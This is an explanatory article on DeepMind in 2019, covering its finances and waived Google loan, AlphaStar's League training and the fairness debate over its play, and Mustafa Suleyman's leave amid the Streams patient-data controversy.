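# DeepMind in 2019: AlphaStar, Mustafa Suleyman's departure, the company's losses and its safety team

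## The company, its owner and its £477 million loss

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google has owned since 2014. In 2019 its program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the video game StarCraft II. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, went on leave and then moved to Google. DeepMind's safety team hired several researchers, including Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI, a rival laboratory in San Francisco. The company lost £477 million that year, and a Google company in Ireland forgave about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The public learned of the loss and the forgiven debt only in December 2020.

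Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and Shane Legg. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Much of the company's best-known research used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Google bought DeepMind for about £400 million in 2014, beating a rival bid from Facebook. Synced's *Alphabet Pledges to Keep Funding AI Subsidiary DeepMind* (2020) gives the price as $600 million. Alphabet, the holding company formed in 2015, owns Google, which owns DeepMind.

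Most of DeepMind's staff did research. A smaller Applied division, under Suleyman, looked for practical uses in health, energy and Google's own products. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) mentions a system that saves energy in data centres and another that improves travel times on Google Maps. The health work began in 2015 and included algorithms to diagnose eye disease and spot head and neck cancers in hospital scans.

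DeepMind's founders resigned from its board in January 2014, when Google bought the company, and Google executives replaced them. Hassabis therefore ran the laboratory without a seat on the board that approves its accounts. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the entry in the British register of companies, now lists two directors, one with an address in Dublin and the other at Google's headquarters in California. The register named Alphabet as the controlling owner until 4 November 2019, when a new British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, took its place, though Alphabet remained the ultimate owner.

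It is unclear how many people worked at DeepMind in 2019. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* gives an undated figure of about 700, and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives about 1,000 as of December 2020. DeepMind does not publish the number, according to the recruitment site eFinancialCareers (2019). Later accounts suggest this is because other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce and charge DeepMind for it. The site estimated pay, pensions and travel at £478,000 per person. If that estimate is based on the 2018 wage bill of about £400 million, it implies about 840 people, a reasonable guess for 2019.

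### The accounts for 2018 and 2019

DeepMind's yearly accounts tend to appear many months after the year they cover, and those for 2018 came out in August 2019. *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) reported that revenue had nearly doubled, from £54.4 million to £102.8 million, while the loss had grown from £302.2 million to £470.2 million. Staff costs were £398 million, up from roughly £200 million in 2017 and £105 million in 2016.

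Those accounts also showed £1.04 billion of debt due for repayment during 2019. Of this, £883 million was a loan from another company in the same group. DeepMind could not have repaid it from its turnover of £103 million, but it had written assurances of financial support for at least another year.

The 2019 accounts appeared on the register on 17 December 2020. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* gives the turnover, the expenses and the loss before tax, and Thomson gives the final loss. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

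| 2019 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Turnover | 265.5 |
| Administrative expenses | −717 |
| Operating loss | about −451.5 |
| Interest and other items | about −9.4 |
| Loss before tax | −460.9 |
| Tax | −15.7 |
| Loss for the year | −476.6 |

The labels on the two small items follow the layout of DeepMind's later accounts, in which only interest and "other income and expenses" come between the operating result and the result before tax. Interest on the Google loan probably makes up most of the £9.4 million. Although DeepMind reported a tax charge of £15.7 million in a year of heavy losses, it did not necessarily pay that amount, because the tax line in such accounts includes deferred tax, an adjustment for tax that belongs to other years.

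Staff and related costs made up £468 million of the £717 million. Between 2018 and 2019, turnover grew by £162.7 million and the loss by only £6.4 million, so DeepMind's total deductions from turnover grew by about £169 million. Staff accounted for £70 million of that increase, and technical infrastructure, related charges, interest and tax accounted for the other £99 million. Computing is a major expense in reinforcement learning because a system such as AlphaStar must play a very large number of practice games to improve.

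DeepMind records research as an expense in the year it happens, a policy set out in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022. A company that builds a factory records an asset and spreads the cost over years, so a research laboratory looks worse in its accounts. DeepMind's discoveries in 2019 therefore added nothing to the assets on its books. When it transferred intellectual property to another Alphabet company on 31 October 2019, a step City A.M. connects with Google's takeover of the health team, the property's book value was nil.

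### The waived loan

At some point in 2019 Google Ireland Holdings, the group company that had made the loan, waived it along with the interest that had built up. DeepMind's later accounts list the waived amount as a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million, about £232 million more than the loan Lanxon reported for the end of 2018. New borrowing and interest during 2019 would explain most or all of the difference.

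DeepMind's loss for 2019 stayed at £476.6 million because the debt its parent forgave did not count as income. Accounting rules separate what a company earns from what its owners put in, and a parent that forgives a loan is putting money in. As DeepMind describes the treatment, the debt is removed from liabilities and an equal credit goes directly to equity, the owners' stake, without passing through the profit and loss account. Had DeepMind booked the forgiven debt as income, its 2019 accounts would have shown a profit before tax of about £654 million.

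The waiver changed DeepMind's balance sheet. At the start of 2021 the company had net assets of £281 million. Without the capital contribution, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets by £834 million. In that sense the waiver helped to cover the losses, as Thomson wrote. It brought in no new cash, since DeepMind had already spent the money. It also changed nothing for Alphabet as a whole, because debts between companies in a group cancel out in the group's accounts.

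The finance magazine CFO correctly treated the waiver as a continuing subsidy. It also repeated Business Insider's view that DeepMind was unlikely to make a profit soon, but the company's next accounts showed one. The reasons for that profit also help explain how much the earlier losses meant.

### What the losses meant

The debate over DeepMind's losses began in August 2019, when only the 2018 figures and the debt were public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), wrote about the losses in *Wired*. *DeepMind Results Raise Questions*, a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes his argument. Marcus granted that the losses could be an investment in research. But DeepMind had lost more than $1 billion in three years with little payoff, and he took this as a sign that deep reinforcement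 learning, its main method, was a dead end. He argued that the method had not brought AGI or practical goals such as self-driving cars any closer, and that it drew money away from approaches based on cognitive science. He also warned that investors might abandon AI altogether if investments of this size brought no return.

Marcus had an interest, as he was promoting a book on the shortcomings of current AI and had just started a robotics company, but his argument still deserves an answer on its merits. The replies collected in the digest were that Alphabet could easily afford the bet, that technology companies that ignore new methods risk losing to those that don't, and that DeepMind had already made data centres and Android phones run more efficiently. In November 2020 its program AlphaFold came first in a scientific competition in predicting protein shapes. This is a better answer to the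 criticism that DeepMind's work had not paid off than to the criticism of its method, because AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures and not through reinforcement learning.

The argument's weak step is inferring from the loss that deep reinforcement learning was a dead end. A loss of £470 million shows that research was expensive, but DeepMind's accounts contain no evidence on that technical question. They do not separate spending on reinforcement learning from other spending, and they expense all of it at once.

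The size of the loss may also have depended on what other Alphabet companies paid DeepMind. The 2019 accounts describe its turnover as "research and development remuneration from other group undertakings", which TechTalks' *DeepMind's annual report* takes to mean that the laboratory's main customer was its owner. A spokesperson had similarly attributed the near-doubling of revenue in 2018 to the team that worked on Google's problems, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*.

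DeepMind made a profit of £44 million in 2020, its first. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reports that turnover more than tripled in a year and repeats a suggestion of "creative accounting". DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump, and a source told the broadcaster CNBC, "I don't think DeepMind has many or any revenue streams." The figures for 2023 and 2024 in the table come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

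| Year | Turnover (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54.4 | −302.2 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826.2 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 102.4 |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 60.9 |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 112.9 |
| 2024 | 1,325.4 | 173.9 |

If the group had paid the same fee in 2020 as in 2019, DeepMind would have lost about £517 million. By 2022 DeepMind calculated its fee by adding a margin to its own expenses. Turnover exceeded administrative expenses by about 9 per cent in 2021, but covered only 37 per cent of them in 2019. On the 2021 terms, the 2019 operating loss of £451.5 million would have been an operating profit of about £64 million for the same work. This supports the reply, at least on whether DeepMind made a profit or a loss.

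Alphabet was not necessarily free to pick any figure it liked. Its *UK Tax Strategy* (2024) commits its British companies, including DeepMind Holdings, to the arm's-length standard, under which companies in one group must charge each other what unrelated companies would. DeepMind's auditors also checked its pricing policy for 2022. But the standard governs the price of a service, and a group still decides which company carries the risk of research. A laboratory that does research on its own account bears the losses and keeps the results, whereas one that works under contract recovers its costs plus a margin and hands over the results. Switching from the first arrangement to the second would produce the jump of 2020. The waived loan, the transfer of intellectual property and the new holding company, all in 2019, would fit such a reorganisation, though this is an inference, and the intellectual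 property may have related only to health.

A fee of this kind is a poor measure of the work's value. Turnover fell in 2022 and 2024, as did expenses. The profits since 2020 are therefore not evidence that DeepMind found customers, nor were the earlier losses evidence that its research had failed. Because the fees cancel out for Alphabet, the £717 million of expenses is a better measure of what the laboratory cost in 2019 than the £477 million loss.

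The sceptics still have a sound point about DeepMind's dependence on its owner. TechTalks observed that there was not yet a market for DeepMind's AI outside Google, and VentureBeat's *DeepMind's big losses and the questions around running an AI lab*, a version of the same article, added that Alphabet might not fund the company indefinitely. The founders were seeking more independence from Google in these years, but the accounts show no outside income that could have supported an independent DeepMind.

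Alphabet kept funding DeepMind. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with freeing DeepMind's scientists to do basic research without worrying much about revenue, and contrasts this with OpenAI, which was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and testing advertisements. DeepMind in turn paid its parent a dividend of £175 million in 2023. But its profits for the five years to 2024 total about £494 million, barely more than its 2019 loss, and when the directors approved the 2024 accounts in July 2025, they still relied on a written promise from Google to support the company for another twelve months.

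## AlphaStar: how it was trained, tested and criticised

One product of DeepMind's spending was AlphaStar, a program that plays Blizzard Entertainment's strategy game StarCraft II. Two players each choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight until one side has no buildings left. Both act at the same time, and neither can see parts of the map where they have no units. The DeepMind team's *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), reports about 10^26 possible choices at each step. A game takes thousands of actions, and only the end shows whether they were good. No single strategy is best, because every strategy has a counter. Earlier programs had not beaten even strong amateurs, although some issued tens of thousands of commands a minute.

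### The first matches

On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in private. It first beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a Zerg specialist who was playing Protoss, 5–0. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates that match to 12 December 2018. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

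Training ran for 14 days and used 16 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for each agent, a separately trained version of the program. In that time, an agent could gain up to 200 years of playing experience. The matches were limited to Protoss against Protoss on one map. The professionals faced a different agent in every game, so they could not study one opponent's habits. AlphaStar also received information about every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human sees one screenful at a time.

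During the announcement, MaNa won a live game against a new agent that had to move its view around the map as human players do. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, ran a discussion during the broadcast, where one viewer noted that AlphaStar could not deal with raids from a flying transport. Gwern thought that a whole group of AlphaStar's units had passed MaNa's army without doing anything.

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, suggests that the agent may have lost because it struggled with the camera, had trained too little, or had flaws, common to all the agents, that MaNa had by then learned to exploit. Korzekwa favours the first two explanations. The losing agent had trained for only seven days, and agents with that much training had lost 94 per cent of their practice games against the agents that beat MaNa in December. One game is too little evidence to decide between the explanations,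 but the third became more plausible when AlphaStar played a wider range of opponents.

### How the October version learned

The *Nature* paper, published on 30 October 2019, describes a substantially new system that could play all three races and had to use a camera. The team first trained one neural network for each race to predict players' next actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. They then refined the networks on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. This imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

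The agents then trained by reinforcement learning in games against each other, receiving +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Trial and error works badly with so little feedback. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. When it first builds aircraft, it uses them badly and loses, so it stops building them before it can learn how to use them well. To prevent this, the team penalised the network for straying too far from human play. They also gave some agents extra rewards for following the build orders of particular human games.

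AlphaStar needed these human examples, unlike DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and Go from scratch. In a smaller experiment, the team rated different versions of the system on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0. A version trained without human data scored 149, well below the 418 scored by the game's "very easy" computer opponent. The version that used human data in every way the team had devised scored 1,540.

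DeepMind still had to decide whom the agents should practise against. In plain self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version and can forget how to beat earlier ones. Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors starts out favouring rock. Training against itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the scissors version loses to the original rock version.

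A known remedy, fictitious self-play, is to train against all past versions equally. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this leads in theory to a mixture of strategies that no opponent can exploit. But it wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's training instead made an agent's chance of meeting an opponent proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent. A higher value of p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The table gives an example with three opponents and p = 2. Its last column shows the shares under an alternative rule, x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents.

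| Chance of winning (x) | (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share under x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The first rule pushes an agent to fix its worst match-ups. An agent trained only to raise its average win rate could ignore a rare strategy that always beats it. The alternative rule helps struggling agents, which learn little from much stronger opponents.

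DeepMind also trained some agents purely as sparring partners. It called the whole population of agents the League. It trained twelve agents at once and regularly added frozen copies of them to the League as future opponents, almost 900 in all.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Each other and all past players | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The main agents | After each copy |
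| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after each copy |

A main exploiter looks for any strategy that beats the three current main agents, even one that would fail against every other opponent. Once it wins more than 70 per cent of its games against all three, or runs out of time, it leaves a copy in the League for the main agents to practise against and starts again. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said that exploiters would probably get through any gap in a defensive wall, and that this taught the main agents to build better walls. League exploiters instead look for strategies that beat the entire population.

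The team tested these ideas in smaller experiments with one map and one race. The table compares four ways of choosing opponents, without exploiters. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
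| Past versions, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent, but it lost most of its games against some of its earlier versions. Mixing the two methods kept the agent strong and removed most of this forgetting. Adding main exploiters then raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

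Each of AlphaStar's twelve agents used 32 TPUs for 44 days, which gives the total of 384 chips reported in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). The finished program could run on a gaming laptop.

### Grandmaster, but not champion

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which pairs players of similar skill and gives each a Match Making Rating (MMR). From July 2019 players on the European server could agree to take part, but they did not know when they faced AlphaStar. The program played 360 games: 90 with a version trained only by imitation, 180 with a version from the 27th day of League training, and 90 with the final version, which won 61.

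| Race | MMR | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players and at Grandmaster level with all three races. Blizzard reserves that rank for the top 200 players in each region.

DeepMind calculated the final ratings itself. During the earlier test, players had noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The team therefore spread the last 90 games over several accounts and worked out the ratings from Blizzard's formula. They checked the method on 200 of TLO's games and got 6,334, compared with the official average of 6,336, so it looks sound. TLO's rating was also higher than the final AlphaStar's with any race.

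Vinyals estimated that 50 to 100 people could still beat the program. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, was harsher, comparing the players AlphaStar beat to benchwarmers in professional basketball in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*. He also noted that AlphaStar had to retrain for each new map, whereas people adapt quickly. The Battle.net test avoided this problem. Blizzard had changed the selection of maps a few weeks earlier, and AlphaStar played only on the four it had already trained on.

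There is no reliable record of a match between AlphaStar and Serral, one of the top players of the time. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) wrote that Serral had beaten AlphaStar's Terran. Another, in the thread *Trap vs Serral Finals Dreamhack last chance*, claimed that AlphaStar's Protoss had beaten Serral 3–0. Both could be true, since AlphaStar used a separate network for each race, but anonymous comments are weak evidence.

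Gwern had argued in January that such distinctions matter little, because the hard part is finding a method that reaches human level, and more computing will then make it better than the best players. The week of extra training between the matches against TLO and MaNa fits this argument. But DeepMind declared the StarCraft challenge complete in October without beating the best player, so nobody found out whether more training would have been enough.

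### The dispute over fairness

In its January announcement, DeepMind said that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. It cited AlphaStar's mean of 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. Critics replied that averages hide short bursts of speed, which can decide a battle. On 29 January DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

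Korzekwa measured these bursts and found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's highest five-second rate was 495 APM and MaNa's was 615. But MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, with precise commands. Korzekwa also examined 15 games between human professionals, who usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat and never clearly exceeded 450, excluding padding. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had a combat burst of nearly 500 APM.

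Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion that speed substantially affected the January results. The zoomed-out view probably helped too, because AlphaStar could control units in several places without using actions to move the camera.

The October version had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October post, explains that one such action can include selecting a unit, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game may count as three. The cap therefore allowed bursts of almost 800 APM in principle, but AlphaStar stayed far below this. Playing Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute against 165 for its human opponents, but its highest peak was 587 and theirs was 1,814.

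The team's experiments also suggest that the new version did not depend on extreme speed. Halving the cap lowered its rating by only 4 points, and removing it lowered the rating by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that an agent without limits spends its training perfecting fast manoeuvres and neglects strategy. But these agents played against other programs, so the experiment does not directly measure how much speed helped against people.

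AlphaStar still had some advantages. It could select units anywhere on the map, and could target places outside its camera view more accurately than people can. TLO called the new conditions "very fair", but he had advised the team and co-authored the paper. Canaan et al. (2019) argue that no game can provide a fair comparison, because AI systems differ too much from people and from one another. That is probably right if "fair" means equal in every respect, but one can still ask whether AlphaStar won by doing things no person can do. It did so to a large extent in January and much less in October.

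### Did the League make AlphaStar robust?

In January, DeepMind wrote that its training method, the League, finds the approaches "least likely to go wrong" and could help make AI safer in fields such as energy. In October it repeated that the techniques would improve the safety and robustness of AI systems in general.

The *Nature* paper contains some support for this. The team trained a separate set of agents to follow 17 strategies and kept them out of the League. The main agents did better against these agents as training went on, and it became harder for the main exploiters to beat the main agents. A measure of how well the whole population resists exploitation rose from 6 to 62 per cent when both kinds of exploiter were added.

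All of these opponents were AI agents, though, and all had started from the same kind of human data. The games on Battle.net were not a strong test either, because AlphaStar was anonymous and its opponents could not prepare for it or try the same trick repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well it would withstand such tactics.

The recordings were less encouraging. Korzekwa describes agents that trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings, or kept to a failing plan. Those recordings predate the final version, but after its release a forum commenter still listed weaknesses for informed players to exploit, including how AlphaStar walled off its base and dealt with air forces. MaNa could also still spot weaknesses, and Churchill thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

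Later research on the board game Go gives more reason for doubt. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program that had become stronger than any human through self-play. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it played Go badly by normal standards. This result shows how serious the problem is, but it doesn't test DeepMind's solution, because KataGo had not trained in a League. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing it. The defences in that study included training KataGo against one attacker after another, much as AlphaStar's main agents trained against exploiters, but newly trained attackers could still beat KataGo.

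League training thus probably makes a system harder to exploit, but it does not make it secure. An exploiter finds only the weaknesses that its training time and skill allow it to find, and only inside a simulation. For StarCraft, the game itself is the simulation, but for a power grid, engineers would first have to build one that included the rare events they were worried about.

### What became of the methods and the researchers

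Other researchers took up the League, mostly for games, and soon found that it needed a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild it for StarCraft II with fewer resources. A single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days, so the researchers designed a new kind of exploiter that kept supplying the main agent with opponents of similar strength. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applied League training to simulated football, and *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposed an exploiter that needs less data. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the extra computation as the main drawback of using three types of agent.

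Several of AlphaStar's leading researchers have since left Google. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023. Oriol Vinyals became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, and left the company in 2026. David Silver, who led the AlphaStar team with Vinyals, founded the company Ineffable Intelligence. Before that, he argued in a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience and rely less on human data, whereas AlphaStar had needed nearly a million human games to get started.

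## Mustafa Suleyman's leave and his move to Google

AlphaStar came from DeepMind's researchers, while Suleyman ran the Applied division and led the company's work on ethics. He came from a non-technical background. He studied philosophy and theology at Oxford, dropped out to set up a counselling service for young Muslims, worked for the London mayor Ken Livingstone, and then started a consultancy whose clients included the United Nations and Shell.

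*DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (Shead, 2019) reports that the Applied division helped Google use less energy to cool its data centres, but that its talks with National Grid, the British energy network company, led to nothing. Suleyman also built DeepMind Health, a unit of about 100 people that worked with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) describes him as a key public face of DeepMind who spoke to officials about the promise of AI and the safeguards it needed.

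### The talks on independence

Suleyman also took part in long negotiations with Google over who should control DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on the company, *The Infinity Machine*, describes several plans. One was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. Neither company would have had a majority, so the independent members could have settled disputes. Another plan would have made DeepMind a "global interest company", a name that suggests a duty to the world as well as to shareholders.

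In 2018 the talks produced a term sheet, an outline of a possible deal, which provided for $15 billion over ten years. That is about £1.2 billion a year at the August 2019 exchange rate, far more than the £717 million DeepMind spent in 2019. But DeepMind's costs rose to about £1.2 billion by 2021, so the money might not have lasted ten years.

None of the plans took effect, and the term sheet never became a final agreement. Alphabet owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so any change needed its agreement, and a board it could not control would have weakened its hold on the laboratory. Google also wanted to make money from DeepMind's research, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The public learned that the talks had failed only in May 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. When Suleyman went on leave in 2019,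 outsiders knew only of tensions between the two companies.

### Streams and the records of 1.6 million patients

DeepMind Health's first product was Streams, a phone app for hospital staff. It checked patients' test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. When it found a problem, it alerted the right doctor or nurse and showed the patient's earlier conditions. Streams did not depend on advanced AI at first, and in 2017 DeepMind still described AI-powered alerts as something for the future.

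DeepMind and the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, tested the app in late 2015 and 2016 using the records of about 1.6 million patients. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated for a year and published *Royal Free* (2017) on 3 July 2017, concluding that the trust broke the Data Protection Act. Patients did not receive adequate information about the test and would not reasonably have expected anyone to use their records in this way.

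The ICO found against the Royal Free because the trust was legally responsible for the records and DeepMind processed them on its instructions. The regulator could impose fines of up to £500,000, but it instead asked the trust to sign a formal undertaking to establish a legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an audit. The trust could keep using Streams if it fixed the problems.

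Suleyman accepted some of the blame on DeepMind's behalf. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), he and Dominic King, a former surgeon who led the health work, wrote that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. They had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had not made themselves accountable to patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also said the first contract with the Royal Free should have been more detailed and DeepMind should have told the public about the project from the start.

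Streams seems to have helped hospital staff. Nurses told DeepMind that it saved them up to two hours a day. Digital Health News' *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave 'until end of the year'* (2019) cites a peer-reviewed paper that found the app cut the average cost of admitting a patient with acute kidney injury by 17 per cent, or about £2,000. These benefits don't resolve the regulator's objection, which was about whether the test was lawful and what patients knew.

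### Google takes over the health team

On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, presented the move as a way to use Google's experience of building very large products to reach millions more patients. According to Shead, Google's executives decided to move the unit into Google Health because they were unhappy about the Royal Free affair. Both motives are plausible. Suleyman lost day-to-day control of the unit as a result of the move.

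The transfer took ten months, partly because each NHS trust had to decide whether to continue under Google. Five agreed, including the Royal Free. According to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, Yeovil District Hospital declined, saying it did not need Streams at the time. The team officially joined Google Health on 18 September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019), while Suleyman was on leave. Six weeks later, DeepMind transferred intellectual property. City A.M. connects this with the takeover, although the quoted entry in DeepMind's accounts does not mention health.

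Critics said the takeover broke a promise. Suleyman had pledged that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services, and had stressed that it operated independently of Google. A DeepMind spokeswoman repeated the pledge in a July 2017 Digital Health News article, *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, and added that the company would never commercialise the data. Julia Powles, a researcher who had studied the NHS deals, called the takeover "trust demolition". Phil Booth of the privacy group medConfidential said that DeepMind's staff had promised not to give Google the data, and that its owners had then handed Google the whole team, "data included".

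DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and decided how to use them. A spokesperson told The Verge (2018) that the data remained subject to audits, access controls, contracts and data protection law, and that the move to Google did not change this. Powles called this argument "a sleight of hand", because DeepMind had said it would never connect Streams with Google.

The critics were right about the pledge as Suleyman had worded it. Streams needed patient data, and it became a Google service once Google ran it. DeepMind could also no longer offer its independence from Google as a safeguard. But the takeover did not show that Google had combined hospital records with people's Google accounts or used them for advertising. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* made a more cautious claim than Powles did,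 that DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment. DeepMind obtained the hospitals' consent for the transfer, but this did little to answer the objection that patients should have had a say.

### The end of the review panel and Google's ethics council

The takeover also ended the main outside check on DeepMind's health work. In 2016 DeepMind had invited nine people, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to review the unit. In its second annual report, five months before the takeover, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) covered the app's clinical usefulness, security, legal position and work with the public, and linked to DeepMind's agreements with four NHS trusts. The panel warned that if the public believed DeepMind shared data with Google, this could delay or undermine work that might help patients.

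DeepMind set up and paid for the panel. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, some members questioned how much information they received, how much force their recommendations had and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The panel had also pressed DeepMind to explain its health unit's business model more clearly.

In November 2018 Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, DeepMind said the panel had been designed for a British organisation and the health team was about to join a global one. That might be a reason to change the panel, but it doesn't explain why it had to close. Google discussed restructuring it, but by April 2019 had apparently decided to disband it.

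That same month Google cancelled its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outside experts it had announced in March to advise on the ethics of AI. Critics had objected to some of its members. Suleyman worked on ethics for Google as well as DeepMind. Turner and Bergen report that he sat on an external panel on AI ethics and on a smaller internal group that vetted particular projects. Google had formed the internal group after an uproar over an AI contract with the Pentagon. This governance work was separate from the DeepMind safety team's technical research.

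### How the explanation for the leave changed

On 21 August 2019 Turner and Bergen reported for Bloomberg that Suleyman had been "placed on leave after controversy over some of the projects he led". DeepMind's spokeswoman said only that he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years". The next day Digital Health News reported that DeepMind said the decision was mutual and that it expected him back by the end of the year. Suleyman called the leave a "break to recharge".

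Bloomberg's account and DeepMind's could both be accurate, since an employee can agree to a leave that the employer wants. Bloomberg linked the leave to controversial projects. The controversy may have weakened Suleyman's position, but it does not explain why he left that summer, two years after the regulator ruled on the Royal Free and nine months after he lost day-to-day control of the health team.

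Suleyman did not return to DeepMind. On 5 December 2019, Hassabis (2019) announced in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that Suleyman was leaving for a new role at Google. Hassabis praised Suleyman's work on energy, Android and health, and did not mention complaints. Suleyman wrote on Twitter that in January he would join senior Google executives Kent Walker and Jeff Dean to work on the "opportunities & impacts of applied AI technologies".

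Shead wrote the next day that the true reason was unclear and that some people suspected tensions between DeepMind and Google were the cause. He added that the period in which the founders could earn further payments from the 2014 sale had ended in March 2019. Suleyman held about 5 per cent of the shares at the time of the sale, compared with 21 per cent for Hassabis. Once the payments ended, he had less money to lose by leaving, but this is not evidence that he wanted to go.

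In January 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a different explanation. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Google and DeepMind then confirmed part of the story in a joint statement to CNBC. They said an external lawyer had helped them look into concerns about Suleyman's management style. As a result, he had begun training to address the concerns and was "not managing large teams". The companies would not say what the lawyer had concluded.

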